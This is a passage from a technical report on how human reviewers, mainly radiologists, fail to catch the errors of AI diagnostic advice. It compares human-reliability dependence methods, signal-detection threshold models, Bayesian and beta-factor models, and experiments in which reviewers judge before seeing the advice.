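A pooled value can still give the right joint failure rate for the cases it came from, but it gives the wrong rate for a different mix of cases. Suppose a reviewer working unaided is wrong on 10% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and has an *a* of 0.1 on the easy cases and 0.7 on the hard ones. Researchers plant wrong advice on a random sample in which 20% of cases are hard. The reviewer is wrong on 32% of the sample, compared with 18% unaided, so the researchers report a pooled *a* of 0.17.

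Half of the AI's errors, however, fall on hard cases. Across all the AI's errors, the reviewer would be wrong 30% of the time unaided and is wrong 52% of the time with the advice, which gives an *a* of 0.31. An analyst who knew the 30% but used the published *a* of 0.17 would predict 42% instead of 52%. The two values of *a* differ only because the mix of cases has changed, since the reviewer treats each kind of case as before.

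How plausible the advice looks should matter in a similar way. A reviewer may reject a mark on an obvious artefact but accept one on a convincing shadow, so a new version of the software could change *a* even if the software's error rate stayed the same. THERP does not represent how convincing a wrong answer is.

### Choosing a level without data

Analysts normally choose a level because they have no data from which to fit *a*. In SPAR-H's table, the level depends on the crew, time, location and additional cues. Advice on a reviewer's screen usually appears at the same time and place as the case, with no further cue afterwards, so the last three factors indicate strong dependence for any reviewer. It's unclear how to rate the crew factor, because an AI isn't a member of a crew. All three groups of aneurysm readers would get the same level, although their fitted values of *a* range from 0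 to 0.63.

A newer rule built from data has the same problem. Yang and Park's regression predicts *a* from six features that two actions may share, including display area and task type. If an AI and its reviewer count as the same on all six, the predicted *a* is 94%, well above every value fitted to the reader studies. Yang and Park did not design the regression for this purpose, but it shows how inaccurate rules based on closeness can be when closeness hardly varies.

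SPAR-H's minimum dependence levels for extra checkers don't help either, because they start with the third error in a sequence and the reviewer's error would be the second.

Whaley and Kelly's account of dependence as a persistent mistaken mindset is more promising than the table. Wrong advice could create that mindset, so an analyst would ask whether the reviewer had formed her own view before seeing the advice and whether anything in the case visibly contradicts the AI. They also list misleading feedback, masked symptoms and heavy workload among the compelling reasons to expect dependence, and each has a counterpart in AI review.

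But Whaley and Kelly gave no guidance on translating such a judgment into a dependence level, so two analysts who agreed entirely about a reviewer's psychology could still choose different levels, one moderate and the other high.

### Does IDHEAS-DEP avoid these problems?

In IDHEAS-DEP, the analyst considers how the first failure changes the conditions for the second, which is closer to the right question. The method's opening checks would flag on-screen advice almost automatically, since the AI and the reviewer work towards the same result at the same time and place. But a flag only leads to further analysis, which may dismiss the concern. For example, Kichline and colleagues treat the effect of closeness in time as negligible if the person has at least four times as long as she needs. If the analyst can't tell how large an effect is, she has to assume it is high.

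With the detailed version, an analyst could describe the reviewer's task twice, once with wrong advice on the screen and once with correct advice, and calculate an error probability for each. She could do the same for novices and specialists, or for missed cancers and false marks. This would remove the need for a single weight.

It would also take her outside the published method, which covers pairs of human failures and counts only increases in the probability of failure. Counting only increases avoids the false optimism of THERP's success equation but leaves out the benefit of correct advice. In the example of 1,000 scans, an analyst who used the radiologist's true error rate of 60% for scans the AI got wrong, but left it at 10% for the rest, would predict an overall error rate of 15%, almost twice the actual 7.8%.

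The detailed calculation also needs numbers for how much a wrong but plausible recommendation raises a reviewer's error probability. IDHEAS-DEP takes its effects from IDHEAS-ECA, which the NRC built for human actions in nuclear plants. An analyst would have to run reader studies to get those numbers for radiologists, and might not need the rest of the method after that.

### Attempts to apply these methods to AI advice

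A literature search in 2026 found no published analysis that assigns a THERP, SPAR-H or IDHEAS-DEP dependence level to a person reviewing an AI's advice, though one may exist. The closest discussion is by Hildebrandt (2026), in *Nuclear AI Wiki*, a digest of six reports on AI agents in nuclear plant operations.

Hildebrandt argues on Nuclear AI Wiki's *SPAR-H* page that analysts could add the AI's reliability and the operator's trust to SPAR-H as further multipliers on the operator's error probability, but that SPAR-H's dependence model needs a structural change. The model links only an earlier action and a later one. With AI advice, the operator's chance of error depends on whether the earlier action was correct, whether the AI was correct, and how the operator responded to the advice.

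More than one condition is indeed needed, and the mismatch between right and wrong advice is the simplest example. But the third item seems more like a result than a condition. If there are only two possible answers, an operator who follows wrong advice has already made the error whose probability the analyst wants to estimate.

For the wider risk assessment, Nuclear AI Wiki's *PSA Integration* page sets out four branches, in which the AI is right or wrong and the operator follows or overrides it. These branches can include the two probabilities that Lee and colleagues used. The page counts overriding a wrong recommendation as a success, but when there are several possible answers, as with the mammogram categories, the reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another.

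Hildebrandt considers IDHEAS-ECA the easiest method to extend because it already represents teamwork. According to Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 5* summary, all the numbers in the worked scenarios are illustrative, and no data from evaluations of AI in nuclear operations existed as of April 2026.

Work on automation more broadly has tended not to use THERP's levels. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri analysed the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. They used Bayesian networks to connect the pilots' errors to causes such as stress and poor training. In one step, stress and degraded attention raised the probability of an incorrect operation from 0.00029 to 0.0008. They leave the failure modes of AI systems and the probability of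 AI errors to future work.

### Using the levels for screening

The levels are still useful for checking whether dependence matters enough to measure. Hildebrandt suggests starting with pessimistic values. Kichline and colleagues describe a similar shortcut of setting the second failure's probability to 1 and seeing whether the final result changes. For a reviewer, that means assuming she catches none of the AI's errors.

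Suppose an AI is wrong on 2% of cases and its reviewer is wrong on 1% unaided. The joint failure rate is 0.02% if their errors are independent, about 1% at high dependence and 2% at complete dependence. If 2% is acceptable, nobody needs to study the reviewer to control joint failures. If the developer claims 0.5%, the reviewer can miss at most a quarter of the AI's errors, which requires an *a* of 0.24 or less. Six of the nine values fitted to the reader studies are higher, so the developer should have to provide evidence about these reviewers and this software.

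In a calculation like this, the analyst should apply the dependence level only to cases the AI gets wrong and use the reviewer's unaided error rate for the rest. She should also not treat high dependence as the worst case, since the least experienced readers in two of the studies exceeded that level.

The levels cannot justify the 0.5% figure, because an analyst with no data could defend any level from moderate to complete dependence, which would put the estimate anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. They also cannot help a hospital choose between two ways of displaying the advice. Both would show the same output on the same screen at the same time, so they would get the same level even if one led radiologists to miss twice as many cancers.

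## Which models represent shared difficulty and influence together?

Strigini and colleagues' sequential model avoids the limits of THERP's single weight, but researchers have to measure the reviewer's error rates when the advice is right and when it is wrong. To predict those rates, a model has to represent the reviewer's own evidence, how much it overlaps with the AI's, and how the advice changes the way she uses that evidence.

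### A threshold that moves with the advice

Signal detection theory represents how suspicious a case looks to the reviewer as a number. Cases with a target, such as a cancer, tend to produce higher numbers than cases without one, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer reports a target if the number exceeds her threshold. Lowering the threshold leads to fewer misses and more false alarms. Her ability to tell the two kinds of case apart is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average numbers for each kind, in standard deviations.

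Robinson and Sorkin (1985) described a contingent-criterion model of computer-assisted detection, in which the person's threshold depends on the computer's output. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, analyse yes-or-no alerts in the same way. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the framework to calculate how much responsibility for a decision remains with the person.

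Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of other cases. Her d′ is then 2.56, and her threshold lies midway between the two averages, 1.28 standard deviations from each. The AI has the same error rates. She lowers her threshold by 0.7 standard deviations when the AI flags a case and raises it by the same amount when it doesn't.

On targets the AI misses, her threshold is now 0.58 standard deviations below the average target, and she misses 28% of them. On targets the AI flags, her threshold is 1.98 standard deviations below the average, and she misses 2.4%. Overall she misses 4.9% of targets, about half as many as she or the AI would miss alone.

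So far the example includes influence but no shared difficulty. To add shared difficulty, suppose that the AI flags a case when its own suspicion score is high enough, and that the reviewer also tends to give low scores to targets the AI scores low. If the correlation between their scores for targets is 0.46, the reviewer working alone misses 30% of the targets the AI missed, the same rate as in the example of 1,000 scans.

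| Reviewer's miss rate on targets the AI misses | Threshold unchanged | Threshold raised by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncorrelated | 10% | 28% |
| Evidence correlated at 0.46 | 30% | 60% |

Shared difficulty alone adds 20 percentage points to her miss rate and influence alone adds 18, but together they add 50. The same shift in her threshold causes more misses among the targets the AI missed, because more of those targets look only slightly more suspicious than her old threshold. An experiment that withheld the AI's flags from randomly chosen targets would find a miss rate of 28%, whereas her miss rate on the AI's real misses would be 60%.

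With these settings, the model also predicts that she misses 1.6% of the targets the AI flags. In the example of 1,000 scans, she was wrong on 2% of the cases the AI got right. The numbers in that example were invented, so the match is not evidence that people behave this way, but it does show that one correlation and one shift can produce a pattern that no single THERP weight can.

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues provides a test of both models on real data. Correct alerts cut the students' miss rate from 49.1% to 8.3%, which in the threshold model corresponds to lowering the threshold by 1.36 standard deviations. If false alerts lowered it by the same amount, students would have left out a safe medicine in about 47% of scenarios, up from 7.4% without alerts. They did so in 64.3%. The threshold model's prediction is therefore well below the observed rate, while THERP's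 equations, fitted to the same correct alerts, predict 84%, which is well above it. Perhaps some students weighed the alert against other evidence, as the threshold model assumes, while others simply obeyed it.

There is direct evidence that advice changes people's thresholds. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* estimated the thresholds of 20 participants and found them highest without computer prompts, lower with incorrect prompts and lowest with correct ones. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment suggesting that d′ also differs depending on whether an alert is present, perhaps because people examine a case more carefully after an alert. A model that allows only the threshold to change would misdescribe a reviewer who hardly looks at unflagged cases, because her d′ is lower for those cases.

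### How far should the threshold move?

A reviewer whose threshold never moved would ignore the AI. She would miss only 10% of the targets the AI missed if her evidence and the AI's were uncorrelated, but she would also miss 10% of all targets, instead of 4.9%. A rational reviewer shifts her threshold to favor accurate advice, so the ideal influence is greater than zero.

If the evidence is uncorrelated, signal detection theory gives the best shift exactly:

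- rise when the AI is silent = ln[P(silent | no target) / P(silent | target)] / d′
- fall when the AI flags = ln[P(flag | target) / P(flag | no target)] / d′

Each ratio measures how strong the AI's output is as evidence, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the AI in the example, silence is nine times as likely without a target as with one, so the best rise is ln(9)/2.56, or 0.86 standard deviations. The reviewer shifts by only 0.7, so she is slightly too sceptical of the AI, even though its silence almost triples her miss rate.

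The next table varies the AI's error rate, which is the same for misses and false flags. The reviewer is unchanged. Half the cases contain targets, and misses and false alarms are equally bad.

| AI's error rate | Best shift | Her misses on targets the AI misses, best shift | All her misses, best shift | All her misses, shift of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.52 | 59% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 0.86 | 34% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
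| 30% | 0.33 | 17% | 8.9% | 10.1% |

With the most accurate AI, she misses 59% of the targets it misses when she uses its advice in the best way. If she shifts by only 0.7, she catches more of those targets, but her overall miss rate of 2.9% is worse than the AI's 2%. With the least accurate AI, the same shift makes her do slightly worse than she would alone.

The best threshold shifts for flags and silence can also differ in size. In an example from Meyer and Kuchar, the aid flags 79% of targets but also 42% of other cases, so its silence is stronger evidence than its flags. For a person with a d′ of 1, the threshold should rise by 1.01 standard deviations when the aid is silent and fall by 0.63 when it flags.

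How bad a miss is relative to a false alarm determines where the reviewer's threshold starts, but not how far the AI's advice should move it. If a miss is ten times as bad, she should lower all her thresholds by 0.90 standard deviations. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, she would then miss 9% of the targets the AI misses, instead of 34%, but she would also report a target in 68% of the cases the AI wrongly flags. Rarer targets similarly justify a higher threshold, whatever the AI reports.

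The best shift also depends on the reviewer's own ability. A novice with a d′ of 1 is wrong on 31% of cases when she works alone. With the same AI, her best shift is 2.2 standard deviations. She then misses 96% of the cases the AI misses, and her error rate is 9.9%, barely better than the AI's. The inexperienced radiologists in the reader studies followed wrong advice more often than experts did. Some of that difference could be rational, but it would still make them weak checks on the AI.

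Minimising total errors can therefore conflict with minimising joint failures. In one dataset from Campagner and colleagues, clinicians judged short endoscopy videos for possible bleeding, first alone and then with a simulated AI's advice. They were right on 73% of readings alone and 78% with advice, while the AI was right on 83%. The published counts imply that, when the AI was right and their first judgment was wrong, they accepted its answer only 37% of the time. Yet on the cases the AI got wrong, its advice raised their error rate from 43% to 51%. Copying the AI every time would have raised their overall accuracy to 83%, but they would have caught none of its errors.

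When the reviewer's evidence overlaps with the AI's, the advice adds less and should influence her less. With a correlation of 0.46, the best shift in the example falls from 0.86 to about 0.63. A reviewer who ignored the correlation and shifted by 0.86 would miss 7.5% of all targets, hardly more than the best possible 7.3%. But she would miss 66% of the targets the AI missed, instead of 57%. Overall accuracy barely changes near the best shift, so researchers who measure only accuracy could easily overlook excess influence.

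### Measuring excess influence

Meyer and Kuchar measure influence by dividing the actual gap between the person's two thresholds by the best gap. A ratio of 1 means she gives the aid the right weight, and a higher ratio means she gives it too much. Researchers can estimate the two thresholds from her hit and false-alarm rates, calculated separately for flagged and unflagged cases. The reviewer who shifts by 0.7 when the best shift is 0.86 has a ratio of about 0.8.

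This calculation assumes that the evidence is uncorrelated. If it is correlated, the targets the AI leaves unflagged are harder than average, which makes her threshold for unflagged cases look higher than it is. In the example with a correlation of 0.46, her apparent gap would be 28% larger than her real one. Researchers can avoid this bias by assigning wrong advice at random, as Lyell and colleagues did.

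The experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review suggest that people give too little weight to good aids and too much to useless ones. People did adjust to an aid's quality in a meta-analysis in Schuler (2024), *Navigating Imperfect Automation*. They were more likely to follow an alarm without checking when alarms were more often right, and they relied more on silence when silence was more often right.

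That adjustment can still go wrong when targets are rare. If 1% of cases contain a target, an AI that flags cases by tossing a coin is right about 99% of the cases it doesn't flag, although the lack of a flag carries no information. The reviewer's threshold should already reflect the rarity of targets. If she raises it again because of the 99%, she counts that rarity twice. Such mistakes are easy to make. In an experiment Schuler describes, 48 physicians had to work out how often a positive test result would be right. They succeeded in 10% of cases when given probabilities, and in 46% when given the same information as counts of people.

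It is unfair to accuse a reviewer of giving advice too much weight if she had no way to learn how much it deserved. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that reported flaws in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, even in principle.

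In Taib and colleagues' screening study, for example, which used a deliberately difficult set of cases, the software marked 65% of the cancers and 70% of the healthy women. A reader who knew this should hardly have shifted her threshold. But a reader who expected the software to perform as it does in ordinary screening had good reason to be reassured by the absence of a mark.

Hullman and colleagues also distinguish four ways a decision can fall short of the rational one. A radiologist may misjudge how often the AI errs, misread the image or the AI's output, combine the two badly, or choose the wrong action given what she now believes. Each can produce the same joint failure. Publishing the AI's error rates might correct the first mistake, but it would not stop her from misreading a mark.

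Even the rational benchmark requires information that a hospital may not have. In Byun and Wilder's model, the decision maker can be unsure how closely the AI's signal tracks the truth, but she still has to know how that signal relates to her own.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Belief-updating models treat the reviewer as revising a probability or an estimate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms on 1% of healthy people. A positive result from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, and positive results from both mean an 83.1% chance if the two results are independent once we know whether the patient is ill.

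Suppose instead that the doctor also raises a false alarm on 30% of the healthy people the AI wrongly flags. If detections are still independent, the chance of disease after two positive results is only about 14%. A doctor who still puts the chance at 83% is neglecting the correlation between the false alarms.

The same paper models shared evidence as a pool of small cues. The person has some of the cues and the AI has others, and the overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If she neglects the overlap, her expected squared error is

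1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

where τ_A is the precision of the AI's signal and T adds up the precisions of the AI's signal, her own signal and what she knew beforehand. (Precision is the inverse of variance, so a more precise signal is less noisy.) Neglecting the overlap costs nothing when λ is zero.

Suppose a human checker's prior knowledge and her own signal each have a precision of 1, so her expected error alone is 0.5, and she already has two thirds of the AI's cues. If the AI is half as precise as she is, its advice raises her error to 0.507. If the AI is as precise as she is, its advice lowers her error to 0.481, though she could reach 0.455 if she allowed for the overlap between its cues and hers. Once the AI is about 1.1 times as precise as she is, it does better alone than she does with its help.

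When overlap is below one half, the AI's signal always helps this person. The paper also argues that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing cues at random from the same pool. That seems optimistic as a general rule. For example, developers might improve an AI first on cues that humans had labelled, which would raise overlap.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for correlation neglect in an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the patient did. The researchers attribute the AI predictions' failure to help to the radiologists giving them too little weight and wrongly treating them as statistically independent of their own information.

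The two mistakes can partly offset each other. In the threshold example, a reviewer who neglected the correlation would shift by 0.86 instead of 0.63. If she also gave the AI only 73% of the weight she thought it deserved, she would arrive at 0.63 by luck. An average shift close to the ideal one is therefore not evidence that she understands the overlap. In the 2023 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to a radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

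A radiologist can give AI predictions less weight than they deserve on average and still follow a wrong one on a particular scan, especially when her own evidence is weak. The finding that radiologists underweight AI predictions is therefore compatible with the reader studies, in which wrong suggestions misled many people.

### Correlated confidence

Many AI systems give a confidence score instead of a flag. Steyvers and colleagues proposed a Bayesian framework in 2022 for combining such scores with human judgments. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) describes a later model of this kind, in which the person's and the machine's underlying scores are drawn from a correlated normal distribution. Researchers can see the machine's score, but they infer the person's latent score from her chosen answer and a confidence rating on a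 scale with a few steps. Fitting the model to many cases gives an estimate of the correlation.

In the simplest yes-or-no version, the condition for beating both parties follows from their two d′ values and the correlation ρ between their scores, given the truth. The best weighting of the two scores has

d′² = (d′_H² + d′_A² − 2ρd′_H d′_A) / (1 − ρ²)

where H is the human and A the AI. This exceeds the better party's d′ unless ρ equals the weaker party's d′ divided by the stronger party's, in which case the weaker score adds nothing. In the running example, the best combination has an error rate of 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for a reviewer who makes the best use of a flag, because a score contains more information than a flag does.

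An equal-weight average of the two scores beats the better party only if the weaker party's d′ is at least 41% of the stronger party's when ρ is zero, and at least 71% when ρ is 0.46. Averaging a very accurate AI's scores with a much weaker reviewer's therefore brings no improvement, and the higher ρ is, the closer in ability the two must be for averaging to help.

Campagner and colleagues object that models like these rest on strong assumptions, such as normal distributions, and show only indirectly when a pair will succeed. A bigger limitation for joint failure is that a formula combines the two judgments after both have been made, so the model estimates shared difficulty but does not represent how a reviewer reacts to advice. For a hospital in which the radiologist makes the final decision, the model would need a shift or an updating rule for the radiologist's judgment.

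The latent correlation also differs from the correlation between errors. In the example, a correlation of 0.46 between the underlying scores produces a correlation of only 0.22 between the errors, so an analyst who confused the two would badly misjudge how much the errors overlap.

### Bayesian networks and the beta factor

A Bayesian network can represent shared difficulty and influence as separate arrows in one diagram. Two arrows run from the difficulty of the case, one to the AI's output and one to the reviewer's decision. A third arrow, from the AI's output to the reviewer's decision, represents influence.

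In the earlier example, 10% of cases were hard, and the AI was wrong on 2% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. Without advice, the reviewer was wrong on 36% of the cases the AI got wrong. If wrong advice raises her error rate from 5% to 15% on easy cases and from 50% to 80% on hard ones, she is wrong on 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong. An analyst could also model a faulty scanner, which makes cases harder for both the AI and the reviewer, or a heavy workload, which affects only the reviewer.

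Each variable added to the model multiplies the number of error rates the analyst needs. With two levels of difficulty and advice that is either right or wrong, the analyst needs four error rates for the reviewer. Adding three levels of experience raises that to 12, and adding two levels of workload raises it to 24. Researchers can't observe difficulty directly, so they would need a stand-in for it, such as how often a separate group of readers gets each case wrong.

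Human reliability analysts often estimate missing probabilities by applying multipliers to base probabilities. In their study of the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Jafarli and Al-Douri took both the base probabilities and the multipliers for conditions such as stress from another researcher's published values. Nobody has established such values for AI advice, and multiplication may be the wrong rule. In the threshold example, wrong advice multiplies a 10% miss rate by 2.8. Applying the same multiplier to the 30% miss rate on cases the AI misses would give 84%, but the rate in the example is 60%.

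The beta factor, which engineers use for redundant equipment, is much simpler. It is the share, β, of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables its twin as well, such as a flood that stops two pumps. If each component fails with probability q, then

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

In the example of 1,000 scans, the unaided radiologist and the AI are each wrong on 10% and both wrong on 3%, which gives a β of about 0.24. But the formula assumes two identical components. With advice, the radiologist is wrong on 78 scans and the AI on 100, with 60 in common. The shared errors make up 60% of the AI's errors and 77% of hers, so β no longer has a single value.

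The beta factor also treats influence as another common cause and does not represent the benefit of correct advice. Engineers can estimate β for equipment from records of similar components. Without comparable records for reviewers, an analyst would have to count joint failures to estimate β, and could then report the joint failure rate directly.

Of these models, the threshold model with correlated evidence is the best starting point for a reviewer who sees flags. It separates shared difficulty from influence, lets right and wrong advice have different effects, and provides a rational benchmark. It failed to predict how the students responded to false alerts, which is a reason to test it on each new task. A belief-updating model suits advice given as a probability. A network requires more data, but is worth using when the analyst needs to know what would happen if working conditions changed.

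| Model | Main parameters | Data it needs | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting threshold with correlated evidence | Both parties' miss and false-alarm rates, correlation, shifts for flags and silence | Readings of the same cases with and without advice, with known answers | Reviewers who search less or obey without weighing evidence |
| Latent correlation | Both parties' accuracy, correlation between underlying scores | Separate human and AI judgments with confidence ratings | How advice changes the reviewer's decision |
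| Belief updating | Precision of each signal, overlap, weight given to the AI | Probability estimates before and after advice | Targets the reviewer never looks at; overlap is hard to observe |
| Bayesian network | An error rate for each combination of conditions | Many cases for every combination, plus a measure of difficulty | Causes the analyst leaves out; borrowed multipliers |
| Beta factor | One failure rate and β | Counts of joint failures | Unequal error rates, benefits of right advice, difference between difficulty and influence |

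## Does judging before seeing the advice make the errors independent?

One way to limit the influence of advice is to make the radiologist commit to a judgment before seeing it. In the example of 1,000 scans, this reduces the errors she shares with the AI from 60 to 30. That is still more than the 10 expected if their errors were independent, because some scans are hard for both.

The result also depends on what happens after she judges. She may be allowed to revise her answer once she sees the advice, or a third person may settle the scans she and the AI disagree on.

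### What the order of work changes

If the advice comes first, the analyst needs the radiologist's error rate with wrong advice on the screen (60%) and with right advice (2%).

Now suppose she judges first and may then revise. On a yes-or-no decision the AI either agrees with her or contradicts her, and we can reasonably assume that agreement never changes her mind. The 30 errors she shares with the AI therefore stand. The AI contradicts her on 70 scans where she is right and on another 70 where she is wrong, so

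joint failures = 30 + 70 × (share of correct judgments she drops)

errors when the AI is right = 70 × (share of wrong judgments she keeps)

Lee and colleagues' model of control-room operators uses the same two tendencies. In the example, showing the advice first has the same net effect as dropping 43% of correct judgments and keeping 26% of wrong ones. Judging first therefore reduces joint failures only if she drops fewer than 43% of her correct judgments after seeing the advice. If she keeps more than 26% of her wrong ones, she benefits less from correct advice than if she had seen it first.

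In the third arrangement, the radiologist and the AI both judge blind, and a third person settles their disagreements. The radiologist and the AI agree on 860 scans, including the 30 that both get wrong, and nobody reviews those 860. The other 140 go to the third person, who can add to the 30 joint failures but cannot correct any of them.

### Settling the disagreements

The third person will probably be wrong on more than 10% of the disagreements, although 10% is an ordinary radiologist's error rate in the example. Either the radiologist or the AI has already misread each of these scans, and a second radiologist is likely to repeat many of the first one's mistakes. She would therefore probably add more to the 30 errors than the 14 expected at a 10% rate.

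Suppose the third person is a radiologist with the same error rates as the first, and the kappa between them is about 0.5, as it was for the two dermatologists in Toups and colleagues' data. The third person could then be wrong on 11 of the 70 disagreements where the AI is wrong and on 38 of the 70 where it is right, which is 35% of all the disagreements rather than 10%.

| Order of work | Joint failures | Errors when the AI is right | All errors |
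|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Advice first | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Blind, third person wrong on 10% of disagreements | 37 | 7 | 44 |
| Blind, third person similar to the first radiologist | 41 | 38 | 79 |

With the similar radiologist, blind reading still prevents 19 joint failures compared with showing the advice first, but it doesn't reduce the total number of errors. A real third reader might do better because she knows the scan is disputed and can take more time over it. She might also do worse if she can see which answer came from the AI and tends to side with it. An analyst can't infer her error rate on disputed scans from her ordinary reading, and needs separate figures for disagreements where the AI is wrong and where it is right.

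A rule can replace the third person, but it has the same problem. Xu and colleagues had people and GPT-5-mini answer the same questions separately, then chose between the two answers by comparing how confident each was. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule could have beaten the model by 8.9 percentage points. The confidence rule beat the model by 0.4 points, with 69.3% correct to the model's 68.9%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in choosing an answer.

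### Experiments that changed the order

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. A simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to ask for it. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among these three designs and pooled them, so they give no separate figure for answering first.

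*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with software that their employer was considering. Eleven saw the software's output alongside each X-ray. The other eight recorded their findings before seeing the output and could then revise them. The correct answer was the majority view of an earlier panel of radiologists, so the figures below cover only the types of finding on which radiologists seldom disagree.

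Two experiments included a condition in which people judged before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge first, see advice first or work without AI. In each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations were deliberately misleading. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) had 86 people decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. When people judged first, they saw the advice only if it contradicted them.

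| Error rate | AI wrong, advice first | AI wrong, judgment first | AI right, advice first | AI right, judgment first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (three designs pooled) | 92% | 73% | 28% | 33% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 38% | 34% | 4% | 6% |
| Yan | 63% | 47% | 34% | 35% |
| Kokje and colleagues | 28% | 38% | 6% | 4% |

(The rates for right advice in the meal experiment are rough, because they come from subtracting the AI-wrong questions from the published averages.)

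When the AI was wrong, judging first clearly helped the trainee teachers, and the pooled designs clearly helped the people judging meals. But the designs did not remove the AI's influence, since people who judged the meals without it were wrong on only 51% of the same questions. In THERP's terms, *a* fell from 0.84 to 0.45. The veterinary radiologists' improvement of 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

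When the AI was right, people in three of the four experiments made slightly more errors if they judged first. These small increases matter because the AI is usually right. In the meal experiment, they cancelled nearly all of the gain from judging first, and overall accuracy was 57% with it and 56% without it. If the veterinary software was wrong on 6% of the findings in the table, as it was on all findings together, judging first cut joint failures from 2.3% to 2.0% but raised total errors from 6.0% to 7.7%. Yan found no significant loss with correct advice, though the confidence interval includes a loss of around 10 percentage points.

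Face matching had the opposite result on both counts. Kokje and colleagues attribute the extra errors on AI-wrong pairs to cases where people saw no advice because their first judgment already matched the AI's wrong answer. When they exclude those cases, judging first does better. But this removes people's own errors only from the judge-first condition. First judgments were wrong on 26% of these pairs, slightly fewer than the 28% when advice came first. The error rate rose to 38% afterwards, when people gave up correct answers. Advice may be especially persuasive when it appears only if it contradicts the first judgment. The AI was wrong on only nine pairs in the experiment, so the result may not hold for other faces.

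### How often people drop a correct judgment

In the face-matching experiment, people dropped 16% of their correct first judgments after seeing wrong advice and kept 41% of their wrong ones after seeing right advice. If the radiologist in the example behaved the same way, she would have about 41 joint failures and 70 errors in total, both fewer than if she saw the advice first.

Yan reports that 10.3% of all answers, not just the initially correct ones, changed from right to wrong after misleading advice. Since 53.5% were right at the end, at most 63.8% were right at the start, so the trainee teachers dropped at least 16% of their correct answers. The results for correct advice suggest that only about half of the first answers were right. The trainees gave their first answers before any advice, so these should have been about equally accurate before misleading advice, which puts the true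 share of correct answers dropped probably nearer 20%. If so, quite a few people must also have corrected themselves after misleading advice, perhaps because they reread the scenario.

The veterinary radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the number the software contradicted. These figures don't separate correct first answers from incorrect ones. If the radiologist in the example changed 5% of her answers in each kind of disagreement, she would lose three or four correct answers and gain three or four. She would still make 100 errors, and the software would have almost no effect on her decisions.

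Specialists who have learned to trust accurate software may drop correct answers more often than the people in these experiments did.

### What it costs

Extra time may be the smallest drawback of judging first. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups, though with so few participants, a difference of more than a minute is possible. Yan's judgment-first group finished somewhat sooner than the advice-first group, which had an extra prompt to reread each scenario. In face matching, people had to decide again on only about 15% of pairs, because the advice stayed hidden when it agreed with them. Sending disagreements to a third person takes more work, adding 140 readings for every 1,000 scans in the example.

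Judging first can also weaken other safeguards. When the veterinary radiologists reported a critical finding that the software had not flagged, those who had judged first wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for those who had seen the software's output from the start. These rates are imprecise, since some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but they fit the idea that people who have committed to an answer take a contradiction less seriously. The judgment-first group also rated the software useful on 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, so a hospital might struggle to keep its staff judging first.

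People may stop putting effort into the first judgment. A radiologist who knows that advice is coming could enter "normal" for every scan and do her real reading afterwards. The record would contain a first judgment, but she would have seen the advice before properly reading the scan. Her unaided error rate would also look worse than it is, which would hide some of the advice's influence. None of the four experiments directly measured whether this happened, and their participants had less reason to cut corners than someone with a long worklist. In the veterinary interface, every answer started as "no", so nobody could tell whether the radiologist had ruled a finding out or never considered it.

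Strigini and colleagues suggest designing the procedure to satisfy the model's assumptions. For example, software could hide its marks until the reader has recorded a location or a reason for her decision. That would make it harder to enter an empty first judgment, though each reading would take longer. A hospital could also compare first judgments with those of readers who expect no advice. If the first judgments are clearly worse, readers are probably waiting for the AI's advice.

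### Explanations and confidence scores

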